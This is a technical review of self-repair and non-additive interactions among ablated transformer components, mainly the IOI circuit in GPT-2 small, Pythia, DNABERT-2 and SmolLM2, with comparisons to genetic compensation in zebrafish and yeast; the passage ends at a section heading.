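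3. Repeat the first run, but give r the saved activation. The drop in the margin is r's contribution, E_r(λ).

A positive E_r means that r supports the verdict. The core has the same value in the first and third runs, so the loss of the core's own contribution cancels out. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here own_r is the part of r's contribution that comes from other sources, and γ_r is how strongly r depends on the core. A direction with a positive γ is called a relay because it passes on the core's signal. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. For one neuron in Qwen, the fitted line has own_r = −1.79 and γ_r = −1.16, so the neuron contributes −2.95 logits in the intact model and −1.79 when the core's signal is gone. Ablating the core would therefore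 raise the neuron's contribution by 1.16 logits, though it would still count against the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose the directions, selecting those whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth. The core could reach 81 of them, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them by predicting the contributions at +½ and −½.

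| Model | Directions with a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at the held-out doses | Rank correlation between weights and the size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The figure of 68 out of 81 comes from a test of whether a direction responds to the core, not whether the response is a straight line. The held-out doses test the shape only weakly, because they lie between doses already in the fit, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. A quadratic curve predicted them with about one-sixth of the line's squared error, in units of the measurement noise. Its extra term hardly changed the slopes, so the curvature is real but small. The line also needs one own value for true statements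 and another for false ones. With a single own value, its predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer holds.

The last column of the table shows whether the weights predict γ. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the weights each direction uses to read the stream. Better alignment went with a larger magnitude of γ in every model. However, alignment predicts only how the magnitudes rank, not their values or the sign of γ, so it cannot be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about equally well with a direction's overall contribution in the intact model.

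LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the directions they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a neuron usually shortens the residual stream, while giving it its partner's value doesn't necessarily do so. The evidence for the law comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and from directions selected for their connection to that answer. The counts of 52 counterweights and 16 relays are therefore weak evidence of how common each is in a whole model.

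### Backup or counterweight?

The standing-opposition and dormant-backup accounts overlap. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its negative slope, but a direction can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. One neuron in Mistral has an own term of +0.095 and a slope γ of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is almost zero while the core is intact and about +0.095 once the core's signal is gone. It is a counterweight by their definition, but it behaves like a dormant backup that turns on gradually. The core's signal may be suppressing the neuron, so that its two inputs happen to cancel.

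The response to a very small loss of signal would distinguish the two accounts. A component with a standing connection should begin to change as soon as the dose drops below +1, whereas a switch should not change until the dose falls below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues took no measurements between +1 and +½, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Freezing the component would not distinguish the accounts, because it does extra damage in both cases.

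They also ran the test on the IOI circuit, varying the signal of two Name Movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Of the ten heads in the circuit that these two could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were Backup Name Movers, so at least some documented backups respond gradually. But the steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, while the steepest of any backup was −0.13.

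The backups are also active as a group in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the eight Backup Name Movers together contributed +0.57 to the logit difference before the three Name Movers were removed and +1.68 afterwards. Their response grew with the number of Name Movers removed. Freezing them at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that their response provides some of the repair. About 80% of the growth in their ablation effects remained when the normalisation was held fixed, so most of that growth is not a LayerNorm effect. Because these heads already support the answer in the intact model and support it more after the removal, they fit neither a pure backup nor a pure counterweight.

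Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models, then divided the compensation into release, backup and normalisation. Release is the drop in suppression from heads that suppress whatever name the model is about to predict, and backup is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. Ablating the ten most important retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

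In the Pythia models, they also cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, so the rest of the model still received the retrieval heads' output. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as they do after a full ablation, but the backup heads barely responded. The suppressors seem to react to the retrieval heads themselves, while the backups react to wider changes in the computation. This is the clearest evidence so far that the two responses have different causes. It appears to conflict with a result from Ahmad and colleagues, who found in GPT-2 small that a head's slope was larger when the weights that control its attention aligned with the Name Movers' output. The conflict may not be real, since the models differ and the GPT-2 comparison included only ten heads.

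The mixture also varies between models. The next table covers ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect. Apart from rounding, the output damage equals the removed direct effect minus the three kinds of compensation. A negative value means that the ablation shifted the output towards the right name.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Output damage |
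|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Ablating these heads in any of the three smaller models would suggest that they did nothing useful, while in the 12B model it would show about two thirds of their direct effect. The smallest model compensates mostly through release and the next two almost entirely through backup. This split depends on which heads the researchers classed as suppressors, because they chose only two per model and any other suppressor that relaxed would count as backup.

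A small net response can also consist of larger responses that cancel out. In the 12B model, the total contribution of the remaining heads outside the suppressor group changed by only 0.07, but freezing the 34 heads that had compensated most raised the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues studied only the IOI task, so self-repair may not decline in larger models for other behaviours.

### Compensation in living cells

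Biologists also distinguish between having a substitute gene and using it. Zebrafish have two related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*, and losing *smyd1b* causes muscle disease. Artificially raising the activity of *smyd1a* rescues the fish, but the fish do not do this on their own. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* therefore calls this a case of redundancy without compensation.

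In other cases, a mutation does raise the activity of related genes, which biologists call transcriptional adaptation. The best-known example came from comparing two ways of disrupting a gene. A mutation permanently changes the gene's DNA, while a knockdown leaves the DNA unchanged and interferes with the messenger RNA, the copy of the gene that the cell reads to make protein. Rossi and colleagues reported in 2015 that zebrafish with a mutation in *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels, had no obvious defects, but knocking down the same gene caused severe ones. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, the activity of a related group of genes, the Emilins, had increased in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish.

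The trigger seems to be the destruction of faulty messenger RNA. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in the message, and the cell breaks such messages down. *Genetic compensation*, a review, describes two mutations in the same part of another zebrafish gene. The one with milder effects led to more breakdown, and blocking the breakdown made those effects worse. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found that mutations in the zebrafish gene *appb* activated two related genes only if the cell broke down the faulty message. The amount of Appb protein made no difference, so the cell was responding to the breakdown of the message rather than to the loss of the gene's function.

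Zeroing a head can shrink the residual stream more than replacing its output with a typical value does. When it does, some of the compensation comes from the ablation method. But a difference between the results of two methods does not prove that either one caused compensation. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* warns that knockdowns in zebrafish often appear to have more severe effects than mutations because the knockdown chemicals are toxic or affect other genes.

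Transcriptional adaptation isn't reliably helpful or constant either. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* found that different mutations in one gene family could raise or lower the activity of related genes in the worm *C. elegans*. In human nerve cells, the response to *APP* mutations appeared early in development and had disappeared by a later stage.

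A system can be robust to losing a component even when no single identifiable component replaces it. *Genotype to Phenotype* lists both regulatory networks and redundant genes as possible sources of robustness. In the earlier model of a growing cell, moving protein towards the slower process reduced the effect of the loss without any gene replacing another. The 34 responding heads in Pythia 12B are more like this redistribution of protein than like a pair of duplicate genes.

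The comparison fails where time is involved, as it did for yeast knockouts. Cells can adjust over hours or generations, but a frozen network keeps nothing from one run to the next, so any ability to compensate must exist before the ablation. A researcher would have to continue training the network with the component missing to give it a similar chance to adapt.

### Why training might produce self-repair

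It is unclear why training produces self-repair, since a deployed model never loses a head. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause may be dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so that the network learns to work without them. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout and the model still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it could have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. The DeepMind researchers conjectured instead that training updates sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

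Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair is a side effect of how models compute. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. If several heads can do a task, the first one corrects the error and leaves nothing for the later ones to correct. If the first is removed, the error remains and a later head corrects it. When they gave the Backup Name Movers the stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But they had the impression that models don't compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis probably applies only to some tasks.

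Standing opposition between components could develop because it corrects the model's overconfidence. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the preference for the right name rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest models, the preference peaked at the output and the suppressing heads were weak. During training, the overshoot and the suppression tended to grow and shrink together. This is only a correlation, and the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

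A training experiment gives the idea some causal support. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage at which models do worse than chance because they copy the repeated name, while the heads that will later suppress it are still weak. Replacing these heads' parameters with those from the end of training moved the early model's behaviour part of the way towards the finished model's. If suppression develops to correct such errors, training need not reward robustness to ablation for self-repair to appear. The heads would suppress less after an ablation because there would be less to suppress.

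## The IOI circuit measured several heads at a time

According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the few published circuits that researchers found by ablating heads in groups as well as one at a time. Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured the direct effects of the other heads in the altered model. They labelled eight heads Backup Name Movers because each had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, a choice they described as arbitrary. This procedure finds heads that matter after the removal, including any that mattered just as much before it.

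### The Name Movers and their backups

Erramilli ablated whole groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over clean prompts from the same template. On one template, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than the 0.813 sum of the separate effects, so the interaction I is about +1.06.

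Removing the backups therefore does about four times as much damage once the Name Movers are gone (1.406 logits instead of 0.350). This interaction can change the model's answer. On a prompt where "Mary" leads "John" by 1.5 logits, the additive prediction leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.69, but the measured joint damage puts "John" ahead by 0.37.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* made a similar comparison using zero ablation, starting from an average logit difference of 2.57:

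| Heads removed | Sum of single-head damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. For a random set of 11 heads, the two amounts are roughly equal. The excess comes from the interaction between the two groups. Removing both groups does 0.72 more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each group separately, while removing either group alone does slightly less damage than the sum for its individual heads.

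### Copy suppression

The two Negative Name Movers, L10H7 and L11H10, also make the Name Movers look unimportant, but by opposing their output. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that L10H7 suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, which is called copy suppression. On an IOI prompt, the Name Movers copy "Mary" to the final position, and the Negative Name Movers then lower its logit. Erramilli suggests that this improves the model's calibration on text in general, even though it lowers the logit difference on this task.

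Erramilli measured the effect on eight sets of prompts, which combined four wordings with both orders of the names. With mean ablation, the average damages were:

- **Name Movers removed:** 0.304
- **Negative Name Movers removed:** −2.270, a large improvement
- **Both removed:** −0.136

If the effects were additive, removing both groups would raise the logit difference by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, so I is +1.830. Removing the Negative Name Movers raises the logit difference by 2.270 while the Name Movers are writing "Mary", but by only 0.440 once the Name Movers are removed, because there is much less to suppress. Equivalently, removing the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 0.304 in the intact model and by 2.134 in a model without the Negative Name Movers.

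Both interactions are super-additive, but for different reasons. The backups also write "Mary" and matter more when nothing else writes it, whereas the Negative Name Movers write against "Mary" and reduce the logit difference less in that case. Single ablations distinguish the two cases here, since removing the backups lowers the logit difference and removing the Negative Name Movers raises it.

Erramilli repeated the measurements with zero ablation. The pair interactions came out in the same order for every set of prompts and both replacement values:

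| Groups | I, mean ablation | I, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name Movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backups and Negative Name Movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| All three groups (three-way term) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The backups probably interact with the Negative Name Movers because the backups also write names, which later Negative Name Movers can suppress. There is also a three-way interaction that the pairwise terms do not capture. With mean ablation, the interaction between the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers grows from 1.83 to 2.15 when the backups are also ablated.

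### How much the Name Movers contribute

These terms add up to the damage from removing the Name Movers when both other groups are already gone:

0.30 + 1.83 + 1.08 + 0.32 = 3.53

This is more than eleven times the damage in the intact model. With zero ablation, the reported figures imply that removing the Name Movers alone improves the output by about 0.12, but the corresponding total is 3.44. The choice of replacement value therefore affects whether losing the Name Movers hurts the intact model, but barely changes the estimate of what they contribute without backups or suppression. However, a model without ten of its late heads is far from its normal state, so the Name Movers may not contribute 3.5 logits in the intact model.

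The individual Name Movers show the same discrepancy between noising (NIE) and denoising (PIE). L9H9's PIE is almost nine times its NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two effects have opposite signs for another Name Mover, L9H6. Restoring L9H6 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.085, the second-largest gain of any head, but corrupting it in a clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.473. Ranking heads by noising alone would place L9H6 142nd out of 144.

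*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives some idea of how the compensation divides between backups and other heads. It reports what each group writes directly towards "Mary" and against "John", before and after the removal of the Name Movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
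| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The documented backups offset less than half of the loss, and the other 133 heads offset slightly more than the backups did. Those 133 include both Negative Name Movers, so weaker suppression by these two heads is probably a large part of the group's change, but the study does not report it separately.

### Predicting new ablations

A large interaction between whole groups may not matter much for ablations that remove only some of their heads. Erramilli tested this with 239 ablations of different subsets of the 13 heads, using mean ablation on one template with 256 pairs of names. The baseline model added up a separate effect for each group. Each effect could be nonlinear, so the model could fit, for example, a case where removing four backups has more than twice the effect of removing two. It couldn't represent cases where one group's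 effect depends on another group.

To add such a dependence, Erramilli multiplied the fraction of heads removed from one group by the fraction removed from another. The table shows how well each model predicted ablations left out of the fit:

| Model | Mean absolute error (logits) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With Name Movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With Name Movers × Negative Name Movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
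| With backups × Negative Name Movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With all three products | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Including the interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers cut the error by about a third. Adding the interaction between Name Movers and backups cut it by only 2%, although the sample deliberately included many ablations that removed two or three Name Movers. The backup effect is strongest when most of both groups are missing, and few of the tested subsets came close to that. The small gain was still reliable, appearing in 199 of 200 splits of the data, compared with 154 for the interaction between backups and Negative Name Movers.

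The improvement from 0.752 to 0.907 is good evidence that the interactions are needed for prediction, at least on this template. But the products are calculated from the number of heads in each group, so they don't show which heads interact.

### Which backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from removing each backup, one at a time, before and after removing the three Name Movers. To remove a head, they replaced its output on each of 1,000 prompts with its output on a matched prompt that had three new names. The next table gives the damage alongside the behaviour Wang and colleagues had described.

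| Backup | Behaviour | Damage in the intact model | Damage without the Name Movers | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | Attends to the first "John" and writes in favour of "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L10H6 | Resembles a Name Mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L11H9 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
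| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L10H1 | Resembles a Name Mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | Resembles a Name Mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H10 | Resembles a Name Mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers barely interact with them. L9H0 is one of the three. The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10, so a head in layer 9 never reads their output and cannot respond to their removal. The same is true of L9H7. Apart from any effect of the final normalisation, these two heads could pass the 2% threshold only because of what they were already writing.

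The eight interactions add up to 1.06, and L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of that. The total is close to the group interactions Erramilli found with mean ablation, but the match may be partly coincidental, because the sum leaves out any interaction that requires two or more backups to be missing.

L11H2, the largest contributor, is an unusual backup because it lowers the logit difference in the intact model, like a Negative Name Mover, but raises it after all three Name Movers are removed. Part of its interaction therefore comes from no longer lowering the logit difference, and part comes from raising it. Removing only L9H9, the strongest Name Mover, hardly changes L11H2's effect (I is +0.01, compared with +0.60 when all three are removed), so an experiment that paired L11H2 only with L9H9 would have missed the interaction.

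The effect of removing L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, changes even more. Removing this head from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but removing it after the Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 0.27. The interaction for this one head is about +1.52, larger than the total for all eight backups. Ahmad and colleagues also found by far the strongest response in L10H7 when they varied the signal from L9H6 and L9H9. They could not establish a reliable linear response in L11H10, the other Negative Name Mover. Most of the interaction between the two groups may therefore come from L10H7.

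*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that L10H6's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the Name Movers were zeroed, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response. They swapped the two names in the prompt instead of zeroing the heads, and varied only two of the three Name Movers. The third, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H6, so its output cannot reach L10H6, and the choice of replacement value is the more likely cause of the disagreement.

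### The chain that detects the repeated name

The earlier part of the circuit works in series, with nine upstream heads detecting the repeated name and passing that signal to the four S-Inhibition heads. If the S-Inhibition heads depend on this signal, removing an upstream head should do less damage once an S-Inhibition head has been removed, which makes I negative.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest was between the Induction head L5H5 and the S-Inhibition head L8H6. Removing L5H5 reduces performance by 1.08 in the intact model and by 0.58 when L8H6 is already removed.

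If L5H5 acted only through L8H6, removing L8H6 would leave L5H5 with no effect. About half of L5H5's effect remains, perhaps because the other three S-Inhibition heads still carry the signal. If L5H5 acts only through these four heads and their shares add, its interactions with them should cancel its whole effect. They add up to −1.01, or 94% of the damage from removing L5H5. The same calculation gives between 81% and 117% for seven of the other eight upstream heads.

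These totals support the idea that the upstream heads work mainly through the S-Inhibition heads. The exception is L5H8, whose interactions add up to about twice its small effect of 0.11. Pair interactions can add up to more than the single effect if the S-Inhibition heads also depend on one another, so the calculation is only a rough check.

### Why removing every head costs less

If every head helps or does nothing, removing all 144 heads should be the most damaging ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Removing only the circuit's heads did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result. They note that Shi and colleagues made a similar observation in 2024 by removing connections instead of heads.

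The four runs are:

| Heads removed | Damage |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone.

Only attention heads move information between positions. Replacing every head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt therefore makes the final position behave exactly as it does in the corrupted run. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so on average the model should favour neither name. Removing only the circuit leaves the other heads with access to the original sentence, and on average they push the model about one logit towards "John". The study does not identify which heads do this or why. Some of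 them may favour names that have appeared more often, and the S-Inhibition heads may normally prevent this from affecting the answer.

The result also complicates a common test of circuits, in which researchers remove everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The loss of 1.44 measures what the other heads contribute alongside a working circuit. It doesn't show that their effect is harmful without the circuit.

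### Why the studies give different numbers

The Name Mover and backup groups contain the same heads in all three studies, so their interaction is the easiest result to compare. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured only these two groups directly against each other. Erramilli added the Negative Name Movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues covered the whole circuit and the heads outside it.

| Study | Prompts | Replacement value | I, Name Movers and backups |
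|---|---|---|---|
| Erramilli | One template | Mean over clean prompts | 1.06 |
| Erramilli | Four wordings, both name orders | Mean over clean prompts | 1.08 |
| Erramilli | Four wordings, both name orders | Zero | 1.27 |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | One wording, "Mary" always first | Zero | 0.72 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 1,000 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator | Matched prompt with three new names | 1.06 (sum of eight single-backup interactions) |

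All the values are positive, and every study found that removing the Name Movers has much less effect than their direct contribution suggests. The largest gap, between 1.27 and 0.72, comes from two experiments that both used zero ablation, so replacement values cannot explain it. The most likely reason is the prompts. The effects also vary a great deal within a study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its average.

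The replacement value matters more for the upstream heads. Erramilli averaged over clean prompts from one template, where a name always repeats in the same place, so the average removes the names' identities but preserves the position of the repetition. This works for heads that copy names, but it would hide much of what the repetition-detecting heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three-name prompts, which also remove the repetition and so make the chain visible.

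The studies do not contradict one another about the backups either, because a group can interact strongly even if half its members barely respond. But the list of eight is a poor benchmark for methods that search for backups, since a method could be penalized for correctly leaving out L9H0, which cannot respond to the Name Movers.

### Testing the geneticists' sign rules

Geneticists read a positive I (a negative interaction on their fitness scale) as a sign of parallel pathways, and a negative I as a sign that two genes share a pathway or that one suppresses the other's effect. We can check these rules against the roles of the IOI heads, but the check is not entirely independent, because Wang and colleagues used a group knockout to identify the backup heads.

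| Pair | I | Genetic reading | Arrangement in the circuit | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and backups | Positive | Parallel pathways | Mostly parallel routes for writing the name | Mostly |
| Upstream heads and S-Inhibition heads | Negative in all 36 pairs | Same pathway | A chain | Yes |
| Circuit and all other heads | Negative | Suppression | The other heads do harm when the circuit is missing | Yes |
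| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | Positive | Parallel pathways | The Negative Name Movers oppose the Name Movers | No |
| S-Inhibition heads and Negative Name Movers | Positive in all 8 pairs | Parallel pathways | The Negative Name Movers depend on earlier steps | No |
| Name Movers and L10H10, L10H1 or L9H0 | Near zero | No evidence of a relationship | Similar behaviour | No |

Reading the interaction between the circuit and the other heads as suppression depends on the amounts of damage as well as the sign of the interaction. Removing the circuit alone causes a damage of 4.75, removing the other heads alone causes 1.44, and removing both causes 3.68, so removing the other heads partly rescues a model that has lost its circuit. In yeast, this can happen when a gene causes harm only after the loss of the gene that kept it in check, and the 118 other heads seem to behave the same way.

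The rules fail for the Negative Name Movers because the parallel-pathway reading applies only when both parts support the behaviour. Removing the Negative Name Mover L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when the S-Inhibition head L8H6 is already removed. The effect of L10H7 shrinks, just as an upstream head's does when part of its chain is missing. But because L10H7 lowers the logit difference, the smaller effect makes I positive instead of negative.

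Checking the single ablations first would prevent this mistake. If removing a component improves the output, a positive interaction means that the component does less harm once the other is gone, so it isn't evidence of a backup. But this check doesn't show where the dependence arises. The Negative Name Movers interact positively with both the Name Movers, whose output they oppose, and the S-Inhibition heads, which act earlier.

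The failure for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 is different. These heads behave like Name Movers, but their effects are nearly additive with those of the Name Movers. Two components can do the same job without interacting if each adds its own contribution. Geneticists handle such cases by comparing interaction profiles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not report the backups' interactions with other groups, so this approach remains untested for these three heads.

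Among the eleven heads measured against all four S-Inhibition heads, interaction profiles separate the nine upstream heads from the two Negative Name Movers. The upstream heads have only negative interactions with the S-Inhibition heads, while the Negative Name Movers have only positive ones, although INT is positive for both groups. Four partners are not enough to distinguish a Duplicate Token head from an Induction head, because all eleven heads have their strongest interaction with L8H6 and their weakest or second-weakest with L7H3.

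Interaction terms also cannot show which of two heads acts first, because I(A,B) equals I(B,A). To find the order, a geneticist would look for one mutation that masks the other, but removing L5H5 does similar damage to removing L8H6, and neither removal fully masks the other. In a transformer, the layers determine the order, so L5H5 must act before L8H6.

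## How often component effects fail to add in other models

The IOI circuit performs one task in one small model, and most of the researchers who measured its interactions already knew about its backup heads. In other models, researchers have found much larger interactions, but also responses that an additive model predicts almost perfectly. The large interactions mostly involve components that researchers had already singled out as unusual or important. These studies show that strong interactions occur in several models, but not how often.

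### Two rows in a DNA model

Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated single rows of MLP weight matrices. Each MLP layer ends with a matrix that turns its neurons' activations into the vector it adds to the residual stream, and each row produces one coordinate of that vector. For example, zeroing row 264 in layer 9 stops that layer's MLP from adding anything to coordinate 264. The researchers focused on high-gain rows, whose outputs reach far higher values than those of a typical row in the same layer.

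DNABERT-2 learns to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. The output measure was its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right piece, so a higher loss means worse predictions. On 256 stretches of the human genome, removing row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 of that layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, so I is +2.01. Either removal alone lowers the typical probability of the right piece by about 2% or less, while removing both divides it by nearly 8.

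Because both rows belong to the same layer, neither can respond to the loss of the other, so the interaction must arise in later steps. It also depends heavily on how much of each row is removed. Halving both rows instead of zeroing them reduced I to +0.053. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the fractions removed, it would have fallen only to a quarter of its size, about 0.50. The model seems to tolerate losing half of each row but fails at some point before both are completely removed.

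The researchers also ablated many combinations of ten high-gain rows, including these two, and tested how well different models predicted combinations left out of the fit:

| Ablation strength | R², additive model | R², with pair terms | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.517 | 0.888 | 54.7% |
| Full | 0.581 | 0.790 | 24.4% |

The additive model in the table uses row effects fitted to the combined ablations. Adding up the damage measured by ablating each row alone did much worse, with an R² of −0.023 at half strength. Adding pair terms to the model reduced the error in all 100 alternative splits of the data at both strengths. The largest of the 45 pair coefficients was for rows 264 and 294, although the fit did not include the ablation of just those two rows.

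A curved output scale could still explain part of the result, because every removal of these two rows raises the loss. However, a shared curve would tend to produce the largest interactions between rows that do the most damage when removed alone, and removing either of these two alone does very little. The pair model also leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained at full strength, and higher-order interactions could account for some of it. Tzanakakis and colleagues ran the same analysis on six rows of another model, Phi-3, and left its response to full ablation unresolved rather than add three-way terms after seeing the data.

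### A removal that undoes another

The same researchers found a different pattern in SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model. They ablated 36 of the 2,048 rows in its layer 7, one at a time, and found two that were catastrophic to lose. Removing row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, and removing row 161 raised it by 287.2%. Row 749 had a higher gain than row 161, but removing it cost only 2.2%. They then removed these three rows in pairs:

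| Rows removed | Sum of single increases in loss | Joint increase | I, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

In the last pair, removing row 161 nearly quadruples the loss, but removing row 749 as well brings it almost back to normal. Geneticists would call this suppression. A rising curve cannot explain it, because removing row 749 slightly worsens the intact model but greatly improves one that has already lost row 161.

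A bug that restored row 161 before removing row 749 would also have made the joint ablation look harmless, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated all the measurements with a separately written program. It zeroed the rows by explicit index, restored them from separate copies, and measured the intact model again after every restoration. Every value came out the same, whichever row they removed first, and the intact loss matched to ten significant figures.

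Researchers don't know why row 161 matters only while row 749 is present. The two rows' weights point in similar directions, with a cosine of +0.395, the highest among all 19,900 pairs of the layer's 200 largest rows. This counts against the simple explanation that the rows normally cancel each other, so that removing one leaves the other unopposed. Rows 227 and 749 are the most opposed pair, with a cosine of −0.398, but their interaction is only mildly super-additive. To find the mechanism, researchers would have to trace how later activations change when each row is missing.

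### The heads around the induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) tested whether the heads that work with the induction heads can be found from a model's weights alone. Wang measured how closely each head's write directions align with later heads' read directions, then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

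The test prompts consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict the second block only by copying from the first, so Wang measured how much lower the loss was in the second block. Fixing heads at their average outputs removed the following shares of this advantage:

- **The five induction heads:** 60.8%
- **The whole community of 30:** 94.7%
- **Random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer:** a median of 1.9%

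Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, each nearly inert when removed alone, carry redundant machinery for copying. The result shows that they matter as a group, but these figures don't establish redundancy. Also removing them adds 33.9 percentage points to the damage, an average of 1.4 points per head. Effects that small would look negligible individually and could still add up to the full amount without any interaction between the heads.

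The missing measurement is the damage from removing only those 25 heads. The two groups are super-additive if that damage is below 33.9%, as Wang's account suggests, and sub-additive if it is higher. Sub-additivity is also plausible because the community's connections include L4H11, a head that gives the induction heads information about the previous token. Removing heads like L4H11 could disable the induction heads even when they are left in place.

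### Heads and MLPs in different layers

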